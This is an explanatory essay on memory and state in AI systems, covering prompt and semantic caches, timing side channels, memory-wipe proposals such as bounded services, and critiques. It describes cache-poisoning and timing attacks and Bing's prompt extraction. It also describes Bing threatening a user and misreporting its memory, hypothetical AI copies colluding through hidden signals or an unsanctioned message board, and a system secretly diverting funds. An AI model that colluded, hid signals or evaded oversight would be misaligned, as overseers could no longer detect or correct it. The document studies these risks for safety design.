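Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, confirmed this cause by running three open models on school mathematics problems with and without the cache that a model uses within a single reply. At 16-bit precision, the two methods produced different token sequences in every case. The differences in tokens disappeared at 32-bit precision.

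*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested caches that carry over from one request to the next, using 80 multi-step tasks in which a model had to call tools. The server handled one request at a time, and the model always chose its most probable token. Without cache reuse, repeated runs produced identical tokens in all ten configurations. With reuse on the server program llama.cpp, the replies of the model Qwen2.5-7B differed from its uncached ones in 37.4 per cent of tasks, and in 82.5 per cent when its weights were compressed to four bits each. In a separate test on mathematics problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net change in accuracy.

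Repeated runs with caching switched on could also differ from each other, because the server still held material from earlier requests. When the experimenters restored the cache to the same condition each time, these differences disappeared. The server therefore behaved like the stateful system y_t = g(x_t, s_t), with the cache as s_t. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports consistent evidence from internal tests, in which switching on prefix caching changed the text of replies to between 30 and 52 per cent of prompts across three model families.

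A server that behaves like this is not strictly stateless, but earlier requests affect its replies only through rounding. Rounding may change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, but it does not give the model an earlier user's name or instructions. The effect matters to a tester who needs exactly repeatable replies, which OpenAI does not promise for identical requests. For someone concerned about what a system can retain, the effect matters much less than the stores in the table.

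OpenAI gives users no way to clear a prompt cache manually and may keep an entry for up to 24 hours. When it announced prompt caching, OpenAI said it always removed caches within an hour of their last use.

### Caches that return stored answers

A *semantic cache* stores complete replies. When a query arrives, the software turns it into a vector and compares it with the vectors of earlier queries. If one is similar enough, the software returns its stored reply without running the model. *LaCache* (2026) sets out to protect this kind of cache. A prompt cache, by contrast, requires an identical prefix, and the model still generates a new reply.

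Suppose one customer asks a shop's chatbot "How do I cancel an order?" and another later asks "How do I cancel an order that has already shipped?" If the vectors representing the two questions are close enough, the second customer receives the first customer's answer, which may be wrong. The chatbot's reply then depends on what earlier customers asked, even if the model itself is stateless.

An attacker can exploit this by planting an answer. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) describes an attacker who rewrites a question that other people are likely to ask, adding text that changes the model's answer but barely changes the question's vector. The system stores the harmful answer, and the next person who asks the ordinary question receives it. The proposed defence deletes parts of the stored question and checks whether the remainder matches the new question better. If it does, a second check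 tests whether the deleted part contributed to the stored answer. Switching off the cache would also stop the attack, but the operator would lose all the savings.

### What response times reveal about other users

A prompt cache also makes replies start sooner, which can reveal information even if the reply's text stays the same. If customers share a cache, a reply that starts quickly suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

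Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this in September and October 2024. They worked as follows:

1. One account, the "victim", sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, up to 25 times.
2. Another account, the "attacker", sent a prompt with the same first 95 per cent and a different ending. The researchers limited the reply to one token and timed it.
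3. For comparison, the attacker also sent completely new random prompts, which could not be in the cache.
4. After collecting 250 times of each kind, the researchers tested whether the two sets came from the same distribution. They reported caching only if a difference at least as large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests, with a stricter limit when they ran several tests.

The tests first used a single user as both victim and attacker, then two users in the same organisation, and finally users in different organisations. The null hypothesis was that the provider stores nothing about the victim's prompt that affects response times for the attacker's later prompts. This is close to the independence definition, but applied to response times instead of replies.

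The researchers detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers, and 7 of these shared a cache among all their customers. OpenAI was one of them, but only for an embedding model, which turns text into vectors. The caches for its chat model GPT-4o mini and for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku were shared only within an organisation, as both companies had documented. The researchers informed the providers before publishing. At least five made changes, and OpenAI fixed the problem with its embedding model.

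The timing test could miss a cache. It found no difference for DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek documented its cache and reported hits in its responses. The audit also produced some evidence of rounding effects in OpenAI's embedding model. When the model responded unusually fast to a repeated prompt, the numbers it returned usually differed from those in its normal responses by roughly 0.00001 to 0.0001 each. Gu and colleagues suggested that OpenAI might be storing the cached values at lower precision, but they could not inspect the system.

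The researchers demonstrated a narrow leak, in which an attacker who already suspects that someone has sent a particular prompt may be able to confirm it. They also tried to reconstruct unknown prompts one token at a time, but failed because they could not reliably detect a single additional cached token. Repeating a measurement did not help much, since the attacker's first attempt puts the guess into the cache. They thought an attack might be easier against a known template, such as a form with a space for personal details.

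In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) repeated the test with OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. He found no sharing between accounts when he called the providers directly, but he found it at all three when he went through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many model providers. OpenRouter used its own account with each provider by default, so all its customers looked like one organisation to the provider. The rate of detected sharing ranged from 4.8 per cent of requests at OpenAI to 100 per cent at Groq. The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own provider accounts.

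Fahey tested only one model per provider, so his results do not show how common the problem is. But they show that another company's software can combine a provider's customers even when the provider separates them correctly. OpenAI now lets a developer give each customer a separate cache key, which it says helps prevent this kind of probing.

### A coding assistant over three sessions

In this invented example, a coding assistant answers each request with a command that the user can run. On every call, its software sends the model fixed instructions, the contents of a plain file called NOTES.md, and the user's request. If a line of the reply begins with SAVE, the software adds the rest of that line to the file. Each session has only one call, so there is no chat history and the file is the only store.

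On Monday the file is empty, and the software sends this text:

```
Reply with one command. To keep a fact for later sessions,
add a line that begins with SAVE.

NOTES.md:
(empty)

Request: The test server is on port 7313 of this computer.
Write a command to check that it is running.
```

The model replies with `curl -f http://localhost:7313` and the line `SAVE Test server: port 7313`. The software writes "Test server: port 7313" to NOTES.md. An assistant without a notes file could have given the same `curl` command, because the user had just typed the port number.

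On Tuesday the user starts a new session with an unrelated job:

```
Reply with one command. To keep a fact for later sessions,
add a line that begins with SAVE.

NOTES.md:
Test server: port 7313

Request: Count the lines in report.csv. From now on, use
long option names.
```

The model outputs `wc --lines report.csv` and the line `SAVE Use long option names`. The software adds the new preference to the file. The port number was in the model's input, but the command didn't need it.

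On Wednesday the software sends:

```
Reply with one command. To keep a fact for later sessions,
add a line that begins with SAVE.

NOTES.md:
Test server: port 7313
Use long option names

Request: Write a command to check that the test server is
running.
```

The model replies with `curl --fail http://localhost:7313`. This is the first reply that the assistant could not have given without the file, except by luck, because Wednesday's request does not mention a port and there are 65,535 to choose from. A newly installed copy would have to guess the number or leave a gap for the user to fill in.

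If the user's request counts as the input, Wednesday's reply fails the independence definition, because earlier sessions change the probabilities of the possible replies. A command containing 7313 is very likely after Monday's session and very unlikely without it.

Strictly, the system stops being stateless on Tuesday, when text from Monday first enters the model's input. Almost any extra text shifts a language model's probabilities slightly, even when the most probable command stays the same. A tester who looked only at Tuesday's reply would see no sign of this shift and could easily conclude that the assistant had no memory.

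If we instead count all the text the software sends as the input, all three calls are stateless. Anyone who sent Wednesday's full text to the same model from another computer would get the same probabilities, apart from rounding differences. The model also cannot check where the notes came from. If a colleague changed 7313 to 7314 in the file on Tuesday evening, Wednesday's command would probably use 7314, although the user never typed that number.

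Deleting NOTES.md would return the assistant to the state it was in on Monday morning. If the developer had used OpenAI's API with default settings, OpenAI would still store the three responses for the rest of their 30-day retention period. They would affect later replies only if the software sent one of their identifiers or copied their text into a new request.

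## The case for wiping memory after every task

If the coding assistant's developer deleted NOTES.md after every session, nobody would have to worry about what the file might contain next month. Some people would apply the same rule to any AI system that does serious work. They would give it one task with a clear end, let it keep whatever notes it needs until then, and return it to its starting state before the next task. Lasting improvements would come only through new versions, which developers can test before release.

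### Bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, K. Eric Drexler argued for picturing very advanced AI as a large collection of services rather than a single agent with goals of its own. These services would include translation, engineering design and the development of further services. Services are typically meant to "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times", and he thought this could remain true of systems far more capable than people.

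The bounds matter because of instrumental convergence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same things useful, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking that even the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could be served by turning everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. But the argument applies to agents whose goals concern the future. Drexler points out that Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it has received. Acquiring more computers would not help with a translation due in a second. If developers select systems for doing such jobs efficiently, he expects them to remove off-task planning along with other waste.

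In his argument about memory, Drexler distinguishes learning from competence. He imagines a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug or a neurological defect. We would still call this person intelligent. Learning and competence are closely tied in people, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a system and then releasing a fixed version. In a table comparing biological evolution with engineering, Drexler lists "continuity of existence" as necessary for organisms and optional for AI systems. An AI system can start when someone needs it and stop when it has finished.

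Using a fixed version need not prevent improvement. Developers can collect data from thousands of self-driving cars, use it to train a better driving system centrally, and test that system before sending it to every car. Each car could then erase its memory of its own journeys without losing what developers could learn from them, provided that the data had reached the developer first.

Drexler says little about memory itself in making this case. He writes that the separate physical memory of digital systems "enables a clean separation of episodic task performance from cumulative learning". In a chapter on preventing AI systems from conspiring against their users, he calls it natural to apply "fixed (hence memory-free)" copies of a system to many problems, which makes their decisions "history-blind". He doesn't tell developers to erase anything in either passage, although people sometimes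 credit him with a rule to wipe a system's memory after every subtask. He also infers that the copies are memory-free because they are fixed, which doesn't follow if the system can store information elsewhere. The coding assistant's model was fixed, but its notes file gave the assistant a memory.

OpenAI published its first GPT-2 paper a month after the report came out, and language models have since developed in ways the report's author did not foresee. He still thinks the services picture fits them quite well. Developers direct one general model to narrow jobs through prompts and further training, and persistent memory remains optional. But he now thinks general agents may be easier to build than he had supposed. Depending on the prompt, a language model can play an agent with modest goals or one that plans to conquer the world.

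The shift from specialized systems to general models makes an explicit rule about memory more attractive. A system that can only translate can't plan long-term, so its developers don't have to stop it from doing so. A general model may be able to, and if it is, any limits have to come from the task and the software around the model.

### Stateless microservices

Companies such as Google and Netflix build their websites from many small programs called microservices, each of which does one job and exchanges messages with the others in a fixed format. Engineers often make these programs stateless, because leftover data can cause faults that are hard to trace. A stricter version of the services picture treats each AI system as a stateless microservice. It combines five rules:

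1. The weights stay frozen while the system is in use.
2. Each task is a *transaction*. When it ends, the software erases all intermediate values and returns the system to the state in which it started.
3. Anything that a later task needs from an earlier one travels in a form that people can read and that a different model could load.
4. The input contains only what the task requires. Developers leave out the date unless the job depends on it, and an air traffic control system does not receive passengers' names.
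5. Before work begins, software checks that the input resembles the data on which developers tested the system. If it does not, the system stops.

In a database, a successful transaction ends by saving its changes. Here the software delivers the result and discards everything else.

The third rule allows a user to continue yesterday's conversation if the software supplies the transcript, which would give the deployed system state in the sense used here. The rule excludes hidden state, such as altered weights or a block of numbers that only one model can interpret. A complete wipe would require dropping this allowance, but a developer who kept it could at least read the transcript before passing it on.

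Removing details from the input limits what the system can respond to. A model that does not know the date cannot behave differently after a certain day, unless it can work out the date from something else. Comparing inputs with those used in testing serves to identify unfamiliar requests, because tests reveal little about how the system will handle them. Software can compare a robot's measurements with the ranges covered in testing, but similarity is much harder to define for open-ended text.

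Supporters expect the scheme to fail if any of these rules is missing, and to need further safeguards that nobody has yet worked out. They also expect the loss of performance to be small.

### One wall, one transaction

Supporters give the example of a bricklaying robot whose software clears its memory when it finishes a wall and has to move elsewhere. The details below are invented.

The site's software requests a wall 4 metres long and 1.2 metres high. It converts the camera pictures into a three-dimensional map of the objects around the robot, and leaves out the date, the customer's name and the plans for the rest of the building. It then checks the request against the test records, which show that developers have tested the robot on walls up to 2 metres high, so the request passes. If the wall had been 3 metres high, the software would have stopped and called a supervisor.

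The robot begins in a saved state, s_0, with no bricks laid and no corrections stored. By brick 90 it has recorded in memory that the row is drifting 3 millimetres to the left, so it places the next bricks slightly further to the right.

When the wall is finished, the robot sends its final measurements to the site manager, and the software overwrites the robot's memory with s_0. The robot starts the next wall without the brick count or the 3-millimetre correction.

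The robot is therefore stateful while it builds a wall, but it carries no state over to the next one. It behaves much like an amnesic machine, which starts every run with a blank tape, except that each run lasts for a whole wall.

Wiping memory after every task does little to limit what the robot accumulates unless the tasks are short, so the bound on time matters as much as the reset. If the developer had defined the task as building an estate of 40 houses, the same rule would let the robot accumulate memories for a year or more.

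### Four benefits and what they depend on

Wiping memory after every task gives errors less opportunity to build up. Suppose each task has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving a harmful entry in memory, such as a wrong measurement or an instruction planted by an attacker, and nobody ever removes one. After 1,000 tasks, the chance of at least one such entry is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. If memory is wiped after each task, the next task always starts without these entries.

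This calculation assumes that the reset clears every place where an entry could survive, and that the starting state is correct. If s_0 contains the wrong brick size, the robot will get every wall wrong, and each reset will restore the mistake.

Wiping memory also keeps test results relevant for longer. If a system completes 3,000 independent test tasks without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate on tasks of that kind is below about 0.1 per cent. If its weights are frozen and wiping returns it to the same state before each task, this estimate applies to the hundred-thousandth task as well as to the first.

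It does so only if the real tasks resemble the test tasks. The input check is supposed to ensure this, but it can compare only the features its designers thought to include. Attackers also do not choose their requests at random. Once they find a request that makes a frozen system fail, they can repeat it until the developer blocks that request or releases a new version.

A third benefit is that wiping memory makes it harder to carry out harmful projects that take months. A bookkeeping system that diverted small sums of money would have to keep track of which accounts it had changed and how it had hidden the changes. If the software wipes its memory every hour, no single instance (running copy) can follow the scheme from beginning to end.

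The same reasoning applies to cooperation between systems. Suppose one AI system designs bridges and another checks the designs. The checker could pass a flawed design today in return for a favour tomorrow, but this bargain works only if tomorrow's instances have some record of it. Drexler lists repeated decisions, shared histories and actions that everyone can observe among the conditions that help systems collude. Collusion is harder when systems make single decisions that other systems mostly cannot observe. He would also use many different systems as critics, since any one of them could expose a deceptive answer.

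This benefit holds only if no single task is enough to cause serious harm and an instance cannot leave messages for its successors in the work it hands over. Copies of one model might also cooperate without exchanging messages, just as two friends who lose each other in a strange city may both go to the main railway station because each expects the other to think of it. Copies with identical weights are even more likely to reach the same answer. Some supporters of stateless microservices recommend using models from separate training runs, which makes such cooperation less likely.

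Finally, investigators can repeat a failed run by resetting the system to s_0 and supplying the recorded inputs. If an agent with a lasting memory fails on its ninetieth day, they also need to know what its memory contained just before the failure.

Repeating a run requires a full record of the inputs, including sensor readings and the random numbers used in sampling. The computation must also be repeatable. Language models do not always meet this condition, because reusing a cache can change the rounding and therefore the reply. Keeping a record of the inputs does not give the system a memory as long as no later task reads it. A developer could also make runs repeatable without wiping, by saving a copy of the memory before each task. Wiping is simpler because every task starts from the same state, so one copy is enough.

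Wiping memory helps by limiting what carries over between tasks, but critics object that it does not constrain what the system outputs during a task. Limiting what the system tries to achieve requires a separate measure, possibly a limit on its objective.

### Short memories and short-term objectives

A system that forgets each task when the task ends is different from a system whose objective covers only the current task. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed an agent called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), which has the short-term objective but keeps its memory. BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, meaning it chooses actions to obtain as much reward as possible.

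BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. The episode ends when the operator leaves the room, and no information can get out before then. BoMAI's actions can therefore affect the outside world only after it has received all the rewards for that episode. It acts only to increase those rewards, so gaining power outside the room would not help it.

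At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the description of its surroundings that is most probable given everything it has observed. At step j of episode i, it then chooses actions to maximise the expected value, according to that description, of

r_{(i,j)} + r_{(i,j+1)} + … + r_{(i,m−1)}

where r_{(i,j)} is the reward at that step and m is the number of steps in an episode. The sum stops at the end of the current episode, but the observations behind the expectation go back to the very first one. If the operator supplies medical data in episode 5, BoMAI can use it to answer a question about cancer in episode 500.

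Cohen and colleagues rely on BoMAI's memory of past episodes to show that it becomes capable. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, and BoMAI learns from the results. It calls on the mentor less often as it has less left to learn, and in the limit its rewards are at least as high as the mentor's would be. If someone wiped its memory after every episode, BoMAI would start each one with its original beliefs and need the mentor as much as it did in the first.

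The safety argument relies on memory too. BoMAI becomes reliably unambitious only in the limit, after many episodes. For the period before that, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on the same design, argues informally that the agent should quickly learn from experience that it receives no more reward in an episode once someone opens the door early. A wipe would erase this lesson. The design is theoretical, since BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, but it shows that wiping memory can remove a safeguard as well as a danger.

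Memory and objectives can be combined in four ways:

| | Objective ends with the task | Objective extends beyond the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory wiped** | A translation service that starts afresh with each document | A trading program that starts afresh each day but chooses trades for their effect on the year's profit |
| **Memory kept** | BoMAI | An investment agent that pursues a yearly target and keeps notes |

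Wiping memory moves a system from the bottom row to the top row but leaves it in the same column. The trading program could still make a purchase today that pays off in December, because the plan would work even if the program forgot the purchase. A developer who wants services with bounded goals therefore has to limit the objective separately.

### Whether goals need persistent state

One argument connects memory and goals more closely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for observations. Another, the inference machine, would use these theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is correct. It would make each estimate statelessly, from the question and its context.

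They divide agency into intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness, and claim that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe. Having a goal means preferring one outcome to another, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. An agent must keep track of this preference to pursue it, so goal-directedness "requires a persistent state". If that is right, a system with no persistent state at all could not have goals, which would be a stronger reason for statelessness than any of the four practical benefits.

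However, wiping memory removes only part of what this argument calls "state". A chess program can erase each game after it ends and still try to win the next one, because its preference for winning comes from its training or code. Bengio and colleagues say that developers typically make language models goal-directed through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, both of which change the weights. Clearing a system's memory does not change those weights. The input to each call can also supply a goal again.

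A reset can therefore remove a goal that a system wrote into its notes last week, but not one that it acquired in training. So the plan for Scientist AI includes a new training method as well as stateless estimates. The method should lead the system towards the single correct probability for each question, so that it cannot choose an answer for its effect on the world. Bengio and colleagues accept that a real neural network would only approximate this ideal, and treat the remaining errors as a research problem.

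## The case that a stateless call proves little about the system around it

Critics of relying on statelessness accept that developers can build stateless calls, since most commercial language models already work that way. But they argue that this is weak evidence of how the deployed system will behave. Their objections concern the loop around the call, the ways replies come back as input, the weights all calls share, and the content of a single reply.

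### A stateless part in a stateful loop

"Stateless" describes a component, and a system built from stateless components can still have memory. Any deterministic stateful system can be rewritten as a stateless function of its input history, so finding a stateless function inside a product does not show that the product lacks memory.

Suppose a shop uses a model to order bread. At 2 a.m. every night, a timer starts a script that reads a one-line notes file, "Usual order: 100 loaves", and sends the line to the model with the day's sales. The model's instructions are to order 10 per cent more than usual if the shelf was empty at closing time, and otherwise to repeat the usual order. The model returns the order and a new version of the line, and the script replaces the old line in the file with the new one.

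Over the next month the shop sells out on five days:

| Sell-out | Usual order in the file before the call | Order placed and saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 |
| 2 | 110 | 121 |
| 3 | 121 | 133 |
| 4 | 133 | 146 |
| 5 | 146 | 161 |

A tester who examined any one of these calls would find that the model had followed its instructions. But if the shop has room for only 150 loaves, the fifth order is too large. Ignoring rounding, each order y_t is guaranteed to be at most 1.1 × s_t, where s_t is the figure in the file. After n sell-outs, the guaranteed maximum is 1.1^n × 100, which grows without limit. If the script restored the original line every night, no order could exceed 110. Whether orders stay within 150 loaves therefore depends on the script, which a test of the model would leave out.

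Supporters of resets can reply that their transaction rule returns the whole system to its starting state, including the notes file, so they never proposed relying on the call alone. If the shop needs to carry a figure forward, they want people to decide exactly what the system stores and to keep it readable. An owner who opened the file and saw "Usual order: 161 loaves" would notice the problem immediately.

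This is a good reply, and both sides now agree that the stores matter. The remaining difficulty is finding them all. Suppose the shop deletes its notes file every night, but Monday's order leaves 40 loaves unsold. The model needs Tuesday's stock count to place a sensible order, and that count includes the 40 loaves, so Monday's call influences Tuesday's through the unsold bread. Any system that acts on its surroundings and later observes them can carry information forward in this way, and resetting the software doesn't undo those actions.

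### Replies that come back as input

A model's replies can also end up in later calls through ordinary office work. A manager asks a model to draft a report on a supplier, and the draft wrongly states that the supplier missed three deliveries. A month later, a colleague pastes the report into a new chat and asks whether to renew the contract. The mistake enters the second call as a fact from a company document. Both chats began with an empty history, and neither used a memory feature. Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026) found in *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful* that outputs can carry state between otherwise separate calls when they re-enter as inputs, without any memory module.

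Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which combined a language model with web search, provided a public example in February 2023. Marvin von Hagen, a student, got it to print what appeared to be the rules its developers had given it, according to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter*. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, reprints a later exchange in which von Hagen gave his name and asked what Bing knew about him. Bing displayed two searches, one for his name and one for "Bing Chat", then replied that he had recently tweeted about its rules and called him a potential threat to its "integrity and safety".

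Information from the earlier chat had reached the later one through Twitter and a search engine. The model probably did not need the web to find its rules, because Microsoft appears to have included them in the instructions for every chat. But it could not have learned from those instructions that von Hagen had extracted them.

A second case is less certain. *Bing's chatbot apparently named me as one of its enemies* (Sundar, 2023) describes a chat in which Bing gave an engineer, Andrew Harper, a list of users who had supposedly been "mean and cruel". Bing included Sindhu Sundar, a reporter at Insider, and claimed that she had asked it to fall in love with her and then rejected it. She could not remember doing so, but she had co-written a story about Bing professing its love in a test chat, and she concluded that Bing was probably drawing on that story. When she asked Microsoft whether Bing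 had used a memory of its chats with her, a representative said no and pointed to information from the internet. If her explanation is right, her article served as the store, and Bing misreported what it retrieved.

Bing's own statements about its memory did not help settle such questions. In another exchange that Willison reprints, a user asked whether Bing could remember their previous session. Bing replied that it stored all its conversations, offered to recall the last one, and produced a blank space. It had no memory of private chats, but it could use web search to find chats that people had published.

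A reply can also pass from one company's system to another's. Willison recorded an example on 23 March 2023. Someone had joked in a comment on the forum Hacker News that Google had shut down its chatbot, Bard. Bard then told a user, based on that comment, that the shutdown had already happened. A tweet showed Bard's reply, a news article covered the tweet, and Bing cited the article when it told users that Bard had been shut down. Neither company could have prevented this by deleting its own chat histories.

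Those who favour resets would deal with this by controlling the input. A service would receive only what its task requires, without access to the open web, and a company could label machine-written documents so that its software can exclude them. This should work well for a bricklaying robot, but it is much harder for a research assistant, whose job is to read what other people have written, because people copy and edit text without keeping the labels. Designers may also overlook a route by which messages can travel. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board around the time of the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

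Some supporters also propose a test for hidden information in the records passed between calls. System A works on a task for 1,000 steps, system B takes over from A's records for 500 steps, and A then resumes. The combined score should be similar to the scores A and B achieve separately. If B suddenly fails to continue the task, A may have stored something in a form that B cannot use.

The test is attractive because people can run it without understanding the records, but it can only detect hidden information that the task depends on. Suppose A writes a clear progress report and also chooses between "finished" and "completed" as a signal to later copies of itself. B can continue the work without noticing the signal, so the score stays the same. The score can also drop for reasons other than hidden information, such as an abbreviation that B was never trained on.

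### The same weights in every call

Resetting a system does not change its weights, so any harmful tendency left by training remains. Suppose a model writes insecure code in response to 1 in 1,000 requests for a login page. Over 100,000 such requests, it will produce about 100 insecure pages, even if the developer clears its memory after every call.

Bing's users saw similar behaviour recur in separate chats. Willison notes that several people obtained effectively the same list of rules by different methods, and that Bing revealed its internal codename, Sydney, to many users although the rules forbade it. Harper told Sundar that he could provoke hostile replies by starting with general questions, waiting for Bing to mention its feelings or thoughts, and then challenging what it had said. This method can start from an empty chat history each time.

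People tend to publish their strangest chats, so these reports do not show how common such behaviour was. The weights may not have been the only cause, either. Willison suspected that Microsoft had relied on written instructions where OpenAI had used human feedback to train ChatGPT, and he singled out the instruction to be "entertaining and engaging". A reset would not have removed either possible cause, because the system returns to the same weights and fixed instructions.

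Shared weights can even replace some kinds of shared memory. The bookkeeping system that diverted small sums might not need its records if every copy would choose the account that had gone longest without an audit. A new copy with no notes could work out which account it would have chosen from the audit dates as they stood yesterday, and infer that yesterday's copy had probably changed that one. If y_1 = f(x_1), a later copy that can see x_1 can recompute y_1 without a stored record of it.

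Random sampling makes this less reliable, because the later copy can then recompute only the probability of each choice. The method works best when one choice is far more likely than the others, and it requires a model that can predict its own behaviour accurately. The example shows that a wipe can leave some of the information a scheme depends on, but it does not show that current models carry out such schemes.

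Supporters of resets reply, with good reason, that recurring faults are easier to find. Tests of a frozen model stay relevant while it is in use, and the developer can withdraw a faulty version everywhere at once. A fault that one copy develops from its own notes may exist only in that copy, so tests of other copies would miss it.

The reply is much weaker for rare faults. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a request has an unusual feature that occurs in 1 in 100,000 requests. The chance that 3,000 randomly chosen tests all miss it is 0.99999^3000, or about 97 per cent. A service that handles a million requests a day would encounter the fault about ten times a day. A separately trained model used as a checker would help if it did not have the same weakness, but developers would have to test for that too.

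### What a single reply can contain

One critic of stateless microservices asked why a system that stores nothing should be expected to obey any meaningful limit on its output. The logic of this objection is sound. Let c be any text at all, such as working instructions for disabling a hospital's alarms. A system that returns c in response to every request follows the rule

f(x) = c

and is perfectly stateless. Statelessness therefore cannot exclude any particular reply. It restricts only how one reply may depend on earlier inputs and replies.

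Bing told von Hagen "My rules are more important than not harming you" in response to a single message that reads like the opening of a new chat. Clearing the history beforehand would have made no difference, but removing web search might have, because Bing would then have had no tweets to react to.

A reply can also be a program that continues running after the call ends. For example, a stateless call can write a script that runs every hour, keeps its own records and calls the model again. Resetting the model will not stop the script.

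Supporters of resets answer that other parts of their scheme limit the model's output. For example, software that controls a robot arm can accept only movements within a safe range. They prefer simple physical or structural barriers of this kind to complicated rules about good behaviour. They compare this to a nuclear weapon, which is safer if someone removes a plug to break the firing circuits than if a program has to check a code.

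Gerald Monroe, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes splitting larger projects into subtasks, validating each one, and filtering the information that the systems receive. His example is manufacturing drones to destroy out-of-control AI systems. Thousands of temporary instances would share the work, so no single model would make the drones.

On this reply, the checks have to constrain the output, because resets do not. A developer could apply the same checks to a system with memory, but they would be harder to design because the checker would also have to consider what the system might have stored. How well the checks work depends mostly on the output. It is easy to check whether an arm has moved outside its permitted area. Finding a deliberate flaw in a chip design is much harder, yet some supporters regard designing an entire chip as a suitably narrow task.

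Checking outputs one at a time also misses harm that builds up outside the system. A factory controller might pass every check because the amount of gas it releases is harmless by itself, but a million such controllers would make the air dangerous. Supporters generally leave such effects to human operators and governments.

### Longer tasks between resets

Bing also provides some evidence for resets. In February 2023, Microsoft limited Bing chats to 5 turns per session and 50 per day (a turn was one question and one reply). Microsoft explained that very long sessions could "confuse the underlying chat model", as quoted in *Microsoft Hits The Brakes On Bing AI Chatbot* in the Australian trade magazine B&T. Harper's method of provoking Bing took several turns, so a shorter session left fewer turns for it.

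A five-turn limit would be impractical for much of the work people now give AI agents. METR measures progress with a "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-4, a model from March 2023, at about three and a half minutes. By May 2026, its estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

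These figures measure how long a task would take a person, not how long a single call lasts or how long the model takes to finish. An agent may make hundreds of calls during one task, with a shared log between them. A rule that wipes memory after every task once separated jobs that would take a person a few minutes, but it could now let a system accumulate notes, files and search results over a job that would take two working days. An instruction that an attacker plants in the first file could influence the rest of the task.

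Developers can divide a long job into shorter tasks and wipe memory after each one. But a job split into 20 consecutive tasks needs 19 handovers, and the information passed on at each handover is itself persistent state. Shorter tasks therefore create more records that somebody has to inspect. Resets work best for jobs that divide naturally into parts with little to pass on, such as work on separate walls or unrelated translations.

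### What missing state rules out

Resets still have some value despite the critics' arguments. If no information passes between two calls by any route, the second reply cannot depend on anything unpredictable that appeared in the first. Suppose a customer types a randomly generated 12-digit number into one call. The model would have a 1 in 10^12 chance of guessing that number in another customer's call. The weights don't contain the number, because training ended before it was generated, and a later copy of the model cannot recompute it.

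A narrow route between calls also limits what can get through. If one task passes only a "yes" or "no" to the next, the next task can start in only two conditions, and a tester can try both. If it passes k bits, there are at most 2^k conditions. The 12-digit number needs about 40 bits, so a single yes-or-no answer cannot carry it, but 40 answers could if a later call could read them all.

A stateless system also can't count 99 identical tasks while behaving well on them and then misbehave on the hundredth. But if the input includes an order number, the system can identify the hundredth task without remembering the others, so the developer would have to remove that number too.

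## The case for keeping memory and governing it

The bread shop's notes file caused trouble when the order reached 161 loaves, but it was also useful, because a shop that keeps selling out should order more. Restoring the original line every night would have prevented both the error and the useful adjustment. The owner could instead have kept the file and changed the script so that it required her approval before saving any figure above 150.

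Supporters of governed memory would generalise this solution. For each store, they would ask what it holds and who can write to it, read it and erase it. They think systems should be distinguished by the answers rather than by whether they have state. A list of preferences that its user can edit and a set of altered weights that nobody can read are both state, but they call for very different precautions.

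### Safety functions that need memory

Some dangers are visible only across several conversations. A person can divide a harmful project into requests that each look harmless, and a system that starts afresh each time cannot connect them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that a misuse monitor that kept evidence across sessions and accounts detected such projects about 30 per cent earlier than one that judged each session alone, although its advantage narrowed as ordinary traffic grew. Only the monitor needs this memory, so a developer could still wipe the assistant's memory after each task, but the deployed system as a whole still has state if the monitor can block a reply.

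OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs that a user might harm themselves or somebody else. A specially trained model writes the notes, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In the company's tests, which spanned several conversations, the new measures improved safe responses by 39 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52 per cent in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, and it chose difficult conversations for the tests, so the figures do not measure how often the notes help in ordinary use. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which suggests that some contained mistakes. OpenAI does not mention any way for users to read or correct them.

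Users may also have disclosed something that changes which answer is safe. A fasting plan that suits most people can be dangerous for someone with diabetes. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) rated real conversations from four countries twice, first alone and then with the health information each user had given in earlier chats. About a quarter of the conversations first rated low-risk were rated high-risk once that information was included. Between 6 and 10 per cent of those first rated high-risk changed to low-risk.

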